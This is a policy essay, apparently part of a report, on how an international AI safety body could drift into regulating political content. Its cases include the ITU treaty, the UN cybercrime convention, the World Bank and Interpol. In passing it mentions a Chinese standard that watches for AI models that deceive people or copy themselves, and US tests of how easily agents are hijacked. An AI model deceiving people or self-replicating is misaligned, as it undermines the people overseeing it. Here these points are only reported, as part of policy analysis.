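On 14 December, 89 states signed the treaty. Although 151 states attended, only 144 delegations were eligible to sign, so counting 89 out of 151 overstates the number of refusals. The split only partly matched the division between governments that censor the internet and those that don't. Russia, China and the Arab states signed, but so did Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and South Korea. The United States, Japan, Australia and most of Europe did not sign, and neither did India, Kenya, Colombia or Costa Rica.

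The states that refused to sign objected more to the treaty's connection with the internet than to any duty it imposed. Terry Kramer, who led the American delegation, said that his country had not come to Dubai expecting "a discussion on the internet". In ITU's *Declarations and Reservations* (2012), Sweden argues that the public internet lies outside the Regulations altogether. It also complains that the resolution quoted selectively from the Tunis Agenda, a 2005 UN summit document. The resolution cited paragraph 35, which reserves public policy on the internet for governments and international organisations, but left out paragraph 55, which credits existing private-sector-led arrangements with making the internet work. The access sentence came so late that delegations had no time to consult their governments.

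The signatories had a good answer in the treaty's text, which excluded content, never mentioned the internet and gave nobody control over names or addresses. It let operators, rather than governments, choose the routes for international traffic. Even Pepper and Sharp, who had many criticisms, thought the lack of provisions on the internet or on names and addresses was good for the internet. The treaty also had useful provisions on roaming charges, emergency numbers and access for people with disabilities. Touré pointed out that the signatories represented most of the world's people and the great majority of those without a connection.

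### Why the exclusion sentence failed to reassure

The articles that the sentence was meant to make safe seemed to contradict it. Pepper and Sharp could not see how a government would carry out the article on bulk messages without dealing with content. If an opposition group emailed a newsletter to 50,000 people who never asked for it, the message would be bulk and unsolicited regardless of its content, so a government could block it under Article 5B and deny that content was the reason. A definition based only on volume and consent would not have prevented this, but the lack of any definition made it easier.

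The duty in 5B was weak. The Asia-Pacific group had told the conference that words such as "should" and "endeavour" make a provision non-mandatory. But the critics mainly feared that governments would cite the article to justify filtering they already wanted to do. An exclusion clause that limits what a treaty requires gives little protection against this, because a government can cite a treaty as an excuse for filtering that the treaty doesn't require. Drafters of an AI treaty could add that nothing in it authorises a member to restrict speech, though governments that restrict speech might refuse to sign it.

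The sentence excluding content did not cover the internet resolution. Article 1.1 limits "these Regulations", and Article 14 describes two appendices as integral parts of them but does not mention the resolutions. The conference could therefore exclude content from the treaty and still adopt a resolution on any subject. The internet resolution told the Secretary-General to keep working for an "active and constructive role" for the ITU in the internet's development. It did not bind governments, but it gave the staff a task, and such tasks can expand a body's work. An AI body's exclusion would need to cover its resolutions, budget and staff as well as its members' duties.

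The treaty could not change the ITU's Constitution either. The Constitution lets members cut off private communications that appear dangerous to state security or contrary to public order or decency, and it prevails over the Regulations where the two conflict. Some signatories asserted such powers on the day they signed. The United Arab Emirates reserved the right to protect its territory from wireless transmissions that would endanger its "cultural values", and Cuba made a similar claim. Malaysia dissociated itself from the treaty's reference to human rights but kept the right of access for states. Russia described the internet as part of each member's national telecommunication infrastructure and reserved the right to regulate its own segment. The treaty never mentions the internet, but it defines telecommunication to cover signals "of any nature", which made it easy for Russia to interpret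 the treaty as including the internet.

Delegates had come expecting consensus, but within about a day a majority had carried the resolution by a show of nameplates and the access sentence by a formal vote. Governments on the losing side could reasonably ask who would later decide what "content-related aspects" meant. The exclusion was only as reliable as the procedure for changing it, and the governments that refused to sign had just seen the conference move quickly from consensus to majority decisions. The same majority might soon get a chance to rewrite the exclusion, because the conference had also asked the ITU to consider reviewing the Regulations every eight years.

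### Whether any text would have worked

There is a strong case that the wording hardly mattered. Ermert reported before the final vote that the American and European camp considered even the slightest implication for the internet enough reason not to sign. The Americas' formal position had been to add nothing on security. The governments that refused also had little to gain from signing, because they could keep the 1988 Regulations and their companies could still make commercial arrangements outside them. On this view, governments that distrusted Russia and China would have found a hidden danger in any draft, and the exclusion sentence could not have persuaded them to sign.

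That probably describes the United States, but it is less convincing for the others. Pepper and Sharp think that many countries might have signed if the access sentence had been left out, and they blame it more than any other dispute for the size of the split. Declarations from Kenya, Colombia and Bulgaria give this view some support. Each begins with a phrase about "signing" the treaty, though none of the three countries signed. The phrase is standard, so it doesn't prove that they had decided to sign, but it suggests that their delegations had prepared to.

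Better drafting and a calmer procedure might therefore have won over a substantial group of hesitant states without persuading the United States. That would have been a respectable result for a telecommunications treaty, but an AI treaty on catastrophic risk needs both the United States and China and would have failed with the same result. Its drafters would have to find out before the final conference whether either government objected to the body's whole subject, because an exclusion clause can't remove that objection.

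### Two treaties side by side

The new Regulations took effect on 1 January 2015, but only for states that had agreed to be bound by them. The 1988 version stayed in force for the rest. When Qatar signed, it declared that the 1988 rules would govern its dealings with other members until both sides had accepted the new ones. Two states that have accepted the 2012 text therefore apply it to each other, but either would use the 1988 text with the United States.

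Having two versions of the Regulations in force has caused less trouble than it might have, because operators can settle most of their business by contract under either one. Perhaps for the same reason, members have struggled to agree on what to do next. The ITU set up two successive expert groups on the Regulations, which reported in 2018 and 2022, and in both, members disagreed about whether the treaty needed revising. Supporters of revision wanted a single modern text for everyone, while opponents thought that competition and commercial contracts had made detailed rules unnecessary. No further conference has met to revise the Regulations, and both versions remain in force. Other forums have taken up some of the subjects that the Dubai conference left out. The UN General Assembly, for example, adopted a convention on cybercrime in 2024.

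The United States left UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, partly over an earlier dispute about content. UNESCO's constitution makes the free flow of ideas part of its work, so nobody could argue that the media were outside its mandate. In the 1970s developing countries, with Soviet support, used UNESCO to call for a New World Information and Communication Order. They complained, with good reason, that a few Western agencies supplied most of the world's foreign news. Western governments and publishers feared that the remedy would be state control of journalists, and a UNESCO commission's condemnation of censorship in 1980 did not reassure them. The United States, which also cited politicisation and poor management, withdrew at the end of 1984 and did not return until 2003. Its withdrawal deprived UNESCO of about a quarter of its budget. The states that rejected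 the 2012 ITU treaty did not need to leave the ITU, because they could fall back on an older treaty. A new AI body would have no older treaty, so a government that rejected its founding text would remain outside it.

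## How content and stability goals could enter an AI body

A government that wants an AI body to deal with content can propose it openly, as Indonesia did in Dubai. It can also accept a narrow treaty and later bring content in through a vague word in the risk list, a shared model test, an incident form, a training course or a bargain over something else. Officials can do this in good faith, because they bring their own country's idea of AI safety to international meetings, and in several countries that idea already includes what a model may say.

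### The rules governments have at home

China's rules are the most detailed. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for generative AI have required services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that incites subversion of state power, damages national unity or spreads false and harmful information. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee turned these duties into a checklist, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The checklist names 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copying protected work, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

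Under the 2024 checklist, a provider keeps at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those the provider tries. The provider also keeps at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these. They cover subjects that include China's political system and history, so a model cannot pass by refusing all political questions. A general paragraph in the same document tells providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons. The document thus puts content control and catastrophic risk under one word, *anquan*, but requires companies to show test results only for content control.

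The purposes of the Interim Measures include national security and the public interest. Communist Party doctrine treats political security, the safety of the Party's rule, as the foundation of national security, so a chatbot that undermines the Party is unsafe by definition. Chinese guidance also makes an international argument, that outsiders can use fake news and automated accounts to interfere in a country's affairs. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the Chinese-backed World Internet Conference, presents China's labelling and safety assessment rules as a response to risks that include cyberattacks and deepfakes. Many people outside China would accept part of that reasoning, since a label on a fake video protects viewers whatever their politics.

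The United States has its own rules about what the models its government buys may say. An executive order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts answers. The government's AI Action Plan, published the same month, also recommended removing references to misinformation and diversity from the national standards agency's risk framework. European governments have moved the other way. They worry about both disinformation and bias, and the EU Code still lists harmful manipulation, so a model could satisfy any one of these governments and fail the others.

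Developing countries press hardest for access to AI. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) says that India and much of the Global South judge AI governance by who can use the leading models and on what terms. *Twenty Years On* (Payne and McDonald, 2026) reports that the Group of 77, now two-thirds of the UN General Assembly, sought money for digital development in a UN review that ended in December 2025. The group got an internal task force to study the funding gap. Access is not a content goal, but states that want it can offer their votes to governments that do have content goals.

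### A broad word in the risk list

Negotiators often agree on a word because each side can read it differently. At a British summit on the most advanced AI in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. It expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about this AI amplifying risks "such as disinformation". The declaration was not binding, so nobody had to decide which statements counted as disinformation. Inspectors would have to decide that if a treaty gave them the same list.

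American officials would probably strike the word "disinformation" from a draft today, but some Chinese scholars still use it. In June 2026 an essay from CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, named cyber operations, biological research, autonomous military systems and large-scale disinformation as AI risks that cross borders. The Chinese edition of the collection containing the essay has a separate essay on cooperation between the two countries against AI disinformation. The other three risks the first essay names would fit in an American draft, so disinformation could be accepted along with them.

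Drafters can look for listed risks that have no measure of harm. If a draft sets a number of deaths for biological weapons but no measure for "manipulation" or "information security", the people who wrote it either haven't thought about that entry or want it to stay open-ended.

### Political questions in shared model tests

A body that can test models for weapons uplift can also test them on politics just by adding another set of questions, which a member can offer to write.

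The US government's testing centre, CAISI, has already combined security tests with a test of political content. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It measured how easily attackers could hijack software agents built on the models and how often the models obeyed plainly malicious requests. It also found that the models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models tested for comparison. The AI Action Plan had asked for this kind of check. The result is useful to an American agency choosing software, but a Chinese laboratory would reasonably see the check as a political test included in a security report.

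If an international body asked both governments for their best safety tests, each could include political questions among them. The clearest sign of such a question would be that its correct answer depends on which government wrote it. Every government would consider useful instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen unsafe, but the same answer about the status of Taiwan would pass one government's test and fail another's. A single "safety score" would hide this difference, because readers could not tell whether a model had lost points over pathogens or over Taiwan.

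### Incident forms that count unrest

An incident system needs categories, and the people who choose them shape what later looks like a trend. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which recorded a rise in AI incidents from about 400 to over 7,900 between 2019 and 2024. The total mixes failures of robustness and digital security with problems of privacy, human rights, transparency and accountability, and these groups make up more than 60% of it. The rise probably means that more is going wrong or that more people are reporting it. It is very little evidence about catastrophic risk, yet an international body that used similar categories could cite a twentyfold rise to ask for wider powers.

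Unrest could enter the same way. China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, grade incidents partly by their threat to social order and by how widely illegal or harmful information spread after an attack on an important website. A Chinese official filling in an international form could use those grades. They could also enter the US–China incident channel, which still has no published criteria.

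A riot started by an AI-generated video would fall outside the mandate even if it killed 60 people, because it would meet the size test but not the requirement of a listed route to harm. This is a good objection to leaving unrest out, since those deaths would be as real as deaths in a power failure. The form should record casualties and damage, with no separate box for "social impact" or "public order". A severity scale based on how many people saw something, rather than how many it hurt, would be an early sign that the body's focus has shifted to content.

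### Training that carries a member's laws

Poorer governments often ask for help writing laws and training officials, and teachers tend to teach the system they know. Vietnam News Agency's *Vietnam promotes global participation in UN Convention against Cybercrime* reports that Vietnam is working with the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and other partners to set up a regional cybercrime centre in Hanoi to provide training and share expertise. Vietnam's criminal code punishes propaganda against the state with five to twelve years in prison. Instructors at the centre will need examples, and Vietnamese police can supply cases in which people were charged over Facebook posts, though the centre may well teach only technical skills, such as copying a hard disk without damaging the evidence.

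In Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), rights groups asked governments to make respect for human rights a condition of funding such work. That would help where democracies provide the money, but it would do little where a donor shares the host's view of propaganda. Some developing countries would also resent having their laws examined before they received computers.

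European money could also export rules, since an EU-funded course for AI regulators would probably teach the AI Act, including its rules on manipulation. China has already offered developing countries training places, and WAICO gives it another place to provide them. A narrow body should check the syllabus, because a donor who chooses the teachers, venue and reading list also chooses the subject. A course on testing for weapons uplift does not need a unit on any country's content law.

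### New subjects as the price of agreement

A government can accept duties it doesn't much want if the other side promises to discuss that government's own priorities later. The promise may be a resolution, a review date or a plan for a further treaty. It is easy to grant at the end of a long negotiation because it doesn't yet oblige anyone to act.

Governments did this in the UN Convention against Cybercrime. Russia, which had sponsored the 2019 resolution that began the talks, wanted the treaty to cover extremist crimes, arms and drug trafficking and offences involving young people, according to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*. Cuba wanted terrorism and hate speech. Neither country got its list into the treaty. But the United Nations' *Draft resolution for consideration by the General Assembly* (2024), which accompanied the finished text, kept the negotiating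 committee in place to draft a protocol on "additional criminal offences as appropriate". GI-TOC, a research network on organised crime, had noticed support for a protocol growing among the Russian-led group before the main treaty was complete.

The first of two ten-day sessions on the protocol is due in December 2026, two years after the General Assembly adopted the convention. At least 60 states must have joined the convention before its parties can consider adopting the protocol, and adoption requires a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. The discussion of more crimes will go ahead even though Mexico, France, Germany and others thought it too early while states still disagreed about the convention's scope.

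### How the cybercrime treaty reached other crimes

The UN cybercrime convention is the closest recent test of keeping a treaty in this field narrow, and its list of crimes stayed fairly short. The text in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) requires members to outlaw ten kinds of conduct, along with laundering the proceeds. Seven concern computers, data and online fraud, and three concern sexual abuse of children and intimate images. The convention also gives police powers that reach much further than these crimes.

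| Part of the convention | Crimes it covers |
|---|---|
| Offences members must create | Ten listed kinds, plus laundering the proceeds |
| Extradition | The listed offences |
| Most powers to collect electronic evidence at home | Any criminal offence |
| Interception of message content at home | Serious offences that national law selects |
| Sharing electronic evidence between countries | The listed offences and any "serious crime" |

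The treaty defines a serious crime as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. If a country can imprison someone for five years for insulting its president, the insult counts as a serious crime even though no computer was attacked. A parliament can also bring another crime within the treaty by raising its maximum sentence from three years to four, without consulting any other member.

The treaty's wide reach came from a practical need. Walker and Oliveira (2024), in *The final call*, write that sharing electronic evidence was the main objective of many governments and drove the negotiations. A detective in Ghana investigating a murder, for example, may need messages held on a server in California, and the ordinary legal route can take months. An earlier United Nations draft left three options open: sharing or collecting evidence of the treaty's own offences, of serious crimes or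 of any crime. Governments chose any crime for most powers at home and serious crimes for sharing abroad.

Unusually, rights groups and technology companies both objected to the UN cybercrime convention. Microsoft opposed a treaty that would apply to "an undefined and unlimited list of activities" and wanted it to cover only crimes unique to cyberspace. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, warned that a targeted instrument was turning into a broad surveillance treaty. EFF, an American digital rights group, objected that governments would have to share evidence of crimes unrelated to computers without adequate safeguards. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on the UNCC ahead of the Signing Ceremony* (2025) raised concerns about surveillance of human rights defenders abroad and harassment of technology companies' employees. The concern about employees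 has some basis, since Article 28 lets authorities order anyone who knows how a system works to provide information needed to search it.

Negotiators added safeguards. Article 6 says that nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights, including free expression. Article 24 requires proportionality and provides for independent review of police powers where appropriate, under each country's own law. A state may refuse a request for help if the conduct isn't a crime at home, or if helping would harm its essential interests. It also need not help if it has substantial grounds to think the request aims to punish someone for political opinions. Iran forced votes on deleting parts of the text, including parts of Articles 6 and 24, and lost. Costa Rica's attempt to add political offences as an explicit ground for refusal also failed.

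These safeguards mostly help when a government wants to refuse a request. Sweden can refuse to hand over a blogger's messages, but if two governments both imprison bloggers, neither has much reason to refuse the other. Article 6 would still forbid them to use the treaty for suppression, though each government would judge its own compliance. Refusal gives even less protection in an AI body with its own inspectors or a shared archive of incident logs, because material that one member must supply could reach all the others.

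National laws may already be moving towards the four-year threshold. *Countries are hiding censorship in 'cybercrime' bills*, by the American free speech group FIRE, describes a Malaysian bill that punishes the use of computer-generated content that falsely appears authentic, if the user intends to break another law. The maximum sentence is seven years, so the offence would qualify for evidence sharing. FIRE suggests that the treaty may encourage harsher penalties for speech. However, Malaysia might have chosen seven years without any treaty, and one bill is not enough to establish whether the treaty influenced the penalty.

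The treaty has not yet taken effect, so nobody can know how often governments will use its evidence powers against speech. It needs 40 ratifications. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) counted three, along with 95 signatories, in early November 2026. China, Russia, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, according to Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a Dutch government treaty record. The United States has not signed and says it is still reviewing the text.

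The drafting is still a warning, because governments fixed the list of crimes but gave the most useful power a wider scope. An AI treaty could do the same if it limited testing to weapons uplift and loss of control but let members request user logs or model records after any "serious incident". Each request would seem reasonable, as it did in the murder case, but the logs would show what people had asked a chatbot about their government.

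### Two AI bodies that changed course

Governments can also remove content goals from an AI body's mandate. In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement came three days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit, so American preferences may have influenced it.

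Although the new remit was narrower in some respects, the institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, set up with the interior ministry, to work on subjects including fraud and child sexual abuse. Its research also still involved politics. In December 2025 its researchers and university colleagues published a study in *Science* in which AI models tried to change the political views of nearly 77,000 people. The study measured how persuasive the models were and did not address which opinions they should be allowed to promote. An international body would find it hard to keep these questions separate once members wanted it to act on the results.

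The international network of such institutes has also changed. The United States convened ten members, not including China, in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. One of the network's first three themes was the risk from synthetic content, such as deepfakes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes a narrower function, measurement rather than safety, but a wider subject, because scientists can measure an advanced model's political leanings as easily as its knowledge of chemistry.

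Both changes were quick because no treaty restricted them. A British minister could restore work on bias as easily as his predecessor had removed it, and the network's members could agree on another theme at their next meeting. Supporters of a narrow body should be encouraged that governments sometimes want a smaller remit, but under such an arrangement governments can add a subject within a week, just as they can cut one.

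### Would Beijing insist on content goals?

China's position on sovereignty gives it a strong reason to keep content out of the body's mandate. Under its Global AI Governance Initiative, companies that supply AI abroad should obey each country's laws. An international body with authority over speech could examine Chinese censorship, which Beijing would strongly oppose. China also needs little foreign help to control content at home, because it already blocks the main American chatbots and licenses its own. If it wants to discuss content with friendly governments, WAICO's purposes are broad enough to allow that.

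China's record in the UN is less reassuring. In 2011 China, Russia and two Central Asian states proposed a voluntary code of conduct under which governments would cooperate to curb information that incites terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermines other countries' political and social stability. A 2015 revision kept the provision on extremist and separatist information. During the UN cybercrime talks, China proposed making it a crime to spread false information that could cause serious social disorder. CADE also reports that China argued human rights should not obstruct police cooperation.

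But China signed the cybercrime convention even though it left out the offence of spreading false information. That suggests China asks for content goals while a text is open but will accept a text without them if it gets other things it wants. The inference is limited because China highly valued the convention's evidence powers, and the protocol gives it another chance to pursue content goals. A treaty on weapons uplift and loss of control would offer police ministries nothing as valuable as those powers.

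Some Chinese experts would favour a short list. In September 2026 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS suggested organising the talks with Washington around misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced AI and systemic risks, three groups taken from the International AI Safety Report. The first two could be drafted tightly, though the report also discusses influence and manipulation under misuse. Its systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy, so the third group would allow in many more issues. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, quotes Zeng telling the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Such statements show real concern about catastrophe among scholars with official connections, but they don't commit the government to a treaty text.

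Dong Ting (2025) says in a China Daily article, *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, that defining AI risk has become an area of international competition. She thinks governments should treat this as part of learning about an uncertain technology. Beijing may therefore resist an American list of risks even when it agrees with every item. Godek and Elmgren give some reason for patience in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, where they find that the two countries can sustain talks on shared dangers when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

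On this evidence, Beijing would probably ask for content language but would not refuse a treaty for lacking a content duty. It would be much more likely to insist on respect for sovereignty and non-interference in internal affairs. Washington might accept that phrase as harmless, because it seems to keep the body out of domestic politics. But the Global AI Governance Initiative also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' social order. If an American model answered a Chinese user's question about the Tiananmen killings, Beijing could call the answer interference and ask the body to investigate. The treaty would have to say that non-interference limits what the body may do and is never grounds for a complaint to it.

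## Legal and institutional limits on scope expansion

A non-interference clause would protect a narrow AI body only if someone could enforce it. International law limits what organisations may do, but their powers can be interpreted broadly and courts seldom enforce the limits. Most of the protection therefore has to come from voting rules, budget rules and review procedures that drafters write into the treaty at the start.

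### Express and implied powers

An international organisation has only the powers its members gave it, whereas a state may do anything that international law does not forbid. Lawyers call this limit on organisations the principle of speciality. A fisheries commission, for example, could not gain the power to grant divorces through a majority vote of its delegates.

However, no treaty can list every power an organisation will need. In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, a Swedish diplomat mediating for the UN. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from a government responsible for such a death. The UN Charter doesn't mention such claims, but the Court advised in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) that the UN could bring one, both for its own losses and for the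 victim's. It reasoned that people the UN sends on dangerous missions could not work independently if they had to rely on their own governments for protection, so the UN must have the unwritten powers "essential to the performance of its duties".

Judge Green Hackworth, who dissented in part, would have implied a power only where an organisation needed it to exercise a power that its treaty expressly granted. The majority started from the UN's purposes and functions, which gave it much more room to imply powers. For an AI body with an express power to test models for weapons uplift, either approach would imply a power to hire biologists and store the results securely. But if the treaty gave the body the purpose of "protecting humanity from the dangers of AI", the majority's approach might also support a power to investigate election propaganda. A narrow list of functions therefore gives limited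 protection if the treaty states the body's purposes broadly. Drafters could also write Hackworth's view into the treaty by providing that the body has no implied powers beyond those it strictly needs for a listed function.

### The Court's refusal in 1996

The clearest case of a court enforcing such a limit concerns the World Health Organization (WHO). In May 1993, its assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. Supporters of the request made the serious argument that no health service could cope with even one nuclear explosion, so prevention was the only useful response, and prevention required clarity about the law.

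In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice declined, by 11 votes to 3, to answer the WHO's question about whether using nuclear weapons was lawful. The judges accepted that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare for them. But that work did not depend on the law, because an attack would cause the same burns and radiation sickness whether or not it was lawful. The WHO's constitution lists its functions in 22 paragraphs, and the judges found that none was sufficiently connected to the legality of nuclear weapons. They also could not imply a power to address legality, because the WHO did not need one to achieve the purposes its members had set.

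The judges also considered the UN system as a whole, in which the UN has general powers, including over the use of force and disarmament, and each specialised agency has one field. They observed that the idea of a specialised agency would have almost no meaning if an agency could rule on the legality of any weapon that affected its goals. They checked the WHO's past practice and found reports on the health effects of nuclear war, but none on its legality. Finally, they rejected the argument that the assembly's vote settled the matter, because a majority can follow every rule of procedure and still adopt something beyond the organisation's powers.

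The test of connection would suit an AI body. Its staff can find out whether a model helps people grow a dangerous pathogen without knowing whether the model's political answers are legal in Beijing or Texas. A government that wanted the body to study those answers would have to explain how the results would change the body's work on pathogens.

The victory for limits was smaller than it appears, though. On the same day, the International Court of Justice answered a similar question from the General Assembly in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), so the states that had opposed the WHO's request still got an opinion they had not wanted. The Court could also rule on the WHO's powers only because the WHO had asked for an opinion. If the WHO had instead published a report declaring nuclear weapons illegal, no state could have sued it in that court, because only states can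 be parties to its cases.

### Organs that interpret their own treaty

Most disputes about an organisation's powers never reach a judge. Delegates, officials and the organisation's own lawyers decide them, and the Court has accepted this as normal.

In the late 1950s and early 1960s the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for some UN peacekeeping. The Soviet government argued that only the Security Council could authorise such operations, but the General Assembly had played a large part in them. The International Court of Justice advised in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), by nine votes to five, that members had to share the costs of the forces in the Middle East and the Congo. The judges wrote that when the UN takes a step that seems appropriate for one of its stated purposes, they presume it has the power to do so. They also pointed out that in 1945 governments had rejected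 proposals to give the Court the last word on the Charter, so each organ must decide on its own jurisdiction, at least "in the first place".

That presumption favours expansion, especially where the purposes are broad, because a critic has to show that the new work falls outside them, while its supporters need only show a plausible connection. The Soviet Union and France still refused to pay, since an advisory opinion is not binding. In 1964 the General Assembly avoided formal votes for most of a session so it would not have to decide whether to take away the Soviet vote. Withholding money can therefore limit expansion informally, but it works far better for a large contributor than for a small one such as Barbados.

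### The World Bank and economic considerations

Since 1944, an exclusion clause in the World Bank's founding treaty, its Articles of Agreement, has barred the Bank and its officers from interfering in a member's political affairs or being influenced by a government's political character. They may consider only "economic considerations" when making decisions.

At first the Bank's lawyers read this strictly. In the 1960s the UN General Assembly asked the Bank to stop lending to South Africa because of apartheid and to Portugal because of its colonies. The Bank replied that its Articles barred it from refusing loans on those grounds.

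The World Bank's reading of its mandate changed after a 1989 Bank report blamed a "crisis of governance" for much of Africa's economic trouble. Officials could see that a loan for a road did little good if ministers stole the money or courts would not enforce a contract. In a December 1990 legal opinion, the Bank's general counsel, Ibrahim Shihata, concluded that the Bank could work on governance where it clearly affected the economy. He allowed work on civil service reform, public accounting and the legal system, but ruled out involvement in elections, party politics and the form of government.

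Before 1996, World Bank staff avoided corruption as too political. That year the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, publicly condemned the "cancer of corruption" and presented it as an economic problem, and the Bank adopted an anti-corruption strategy the next year. In 2023 it stopped new lending to Uganda because of a harsh law against homosexuality, then resumed in 2025. The Bank said the pause was meant to protect people from being excluded from its projects, but it arguably came close to judging Uganda's politics.

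Members never amended the exclusion clause. An amendment would have needed the support of three-fifths of the members with 85% of the votes, and the United States alone holds more than 15%, enough to block an amendment. But none was needed, because the Bank's own executive directors interpret its Articles, and their decisions can be appealed only to its board of governors.

Much of this expansion was good policy, because stolen loans don't fund the projects they were meant for. But the clause was a weak limit on scope, since it excluded politics but admitted anything with an economic effect, which nearly all political matters have. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if it let the body consider only matters "relevant to catastrophic risk". A member could argue that false news increases the danger of war, and that war between nuclear powers is a catastrophe. To prevent this, the treaty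 would have to exclude content from the body's mandate, whatever its alleged consequences.

### Interpol's ban on political work

Interpol, which connects police forces in 196 countries, has a stronger clause. Article 3 of its constitution makes it "strictly forbidden" for the organisation to undertake activities of a "political, military, religious or racial character" (quoted in Friling Law's *How To Challenge Politically Motivated And Abusive INTERPOL Red Notices*, 2026). Unlike the ITU's sentence on content, Article 3 binds the organisation itself, and Interpol employs people to apply it.

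Article 3 of Interpol's constitution bars it from political activities, but Interpol can't apply the ban literally because terrorism and coups involve both crime and politics. It therefore asks which element predominates. The factors include the charges, the person's status, the requesting country's record and the political situation there, according to Friling Law. A politician accused of shooting his wife can still be an ordinary murder suspect. Interpol acknowledges in its account of its own practice that its interpretation of Article 3 has evolved and that its governing bodies had to give guidance on terrorism.

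The main test is Red Notices, which are requests for police worldwide to find a person and, where national law permits, arrest them pending extradition. A task force at Interpol's headquarters checks each request before publication. Afterwards, the person can complain to the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF), an independent body whose deletion orders bind Interpol. Police can also send a "diffusion", a similar request that goes directly to other countries. Interpol usually reviews diffusions too, but only after the other countries have received them, as EJIL: Talk!'s *The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch* (2026) explains.

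Both reviewers handle many cases. The task force refused or cancelled 2,462 notices and diffusions in 2024, up from 1,598 in 2023, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of Interpol Red Notices issued*. These refusals and cancellations cover every kind of rule breach, so the total doesn't show how many requests were political. Interpol issued 15,548 Red Notices in 2024. Red Notice Law Journal's *Lyon, France* (2026) reports that the CCF received 975 admissible requests in 2017 and 2,586 in 2024, although some of these were only requests to see a file.

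Leaked documents give a better idea of political misuse. At least 700 people challenged Russian requests over ten years, and Interpol cancelled more than 400 of those requests as predominantly political, according to Mediafax's *Documente scurse ridică suspiciuni privind modul în care Rusia folosește Interpol*, which summarises a BBC investigation. About 90% of Russia's requests still passed the first check in 2024, but many of those presumably concerned real thieves and murderers, so that figure alone doesn't prove much. The 400 cancellations are stronger evidence that the first check often fails. Interpol told the BBC that some accusations contained errors or misunderstood its system, according to JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents*.

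A correction can come too late to be of much help to the person concerned. In July 2021, police in Morocco detained Idris Hasan, a Uyghur activist from China, on a Chinese Red Notice while he was changing planes. Interpol cancelled the notice the following month, but he spent 43 months in jail, according to Tatlow (2026), in *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'*. Interpol keeps secret which countries it has disciplined for misuse. It told Tatlow that confidentiality encourages those countries to cooperate and avoids politicising the process.

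National police bureaus also send one another tens of millions of direct messages a year over Interpol's network, compared with 27,525 notices and 30,015 diffusions in 2025. Interpol's members voted in 2024 to limit its staff's access to messages not copied to them, according to EJIL: Talk!. Staff now need permission to read such a message unless they learn of a possible breach of the rules, and in 2025 members restricted the CCF in a similar way. When Interpol deletes a notice for political reasons, it advises the country concerned not to use its channels in that case, according to INTERPOL's *Compliance and review*. But Mediafax reports that after Interpol refused Red Notices for exiled critics, Russian officials used the messaging system to ask foreign police for the critics' whereabouts.

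Interpol's Article 3 has protected hundreds of people, more than most exclusion clauses have, but political requests can move to channels the reviewers can't see. An AI body should give its reviewers access to everything that passes through it, including incident messages and requests for user logs. It would have an advantage over Interpol if it carried out only a few hundred inspections a year, because it could review the questions for every inspection beforehand.

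The clause also doesn't limit growth in subjects it doesn't name. At their 2026 assembly in Hong Kong, Interpol's members passed resolutions on subjects including AI-enabled cybercrime (INTERPOL, 2026). They also made permanent the Silver Notice, which helps police trace a suspect's assets. Ben Keith, a lawyer who represents people in such cases, told Tatlow that the Silver Notice has fewer checks than a Red Notice and is harder to remove.

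### Sixty members and a resolution

Voting rules are the usual defence against adding new subjects to a body's mandate. If an AI body's treaty counts votes for an amendment as a share of the whole membership, abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against.

| How members change the body's work | Votes needed | Members who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment by simple majority | 31 | 30 |
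| Amendment by two-thirds | 40 | 21 |
| Amendment by two-thirds, including the United States and China | 40, with both countries among them | 21, or either of those two alone |
| Resolution by simple majority of those voting, if 44 vote | 23 | 22 |

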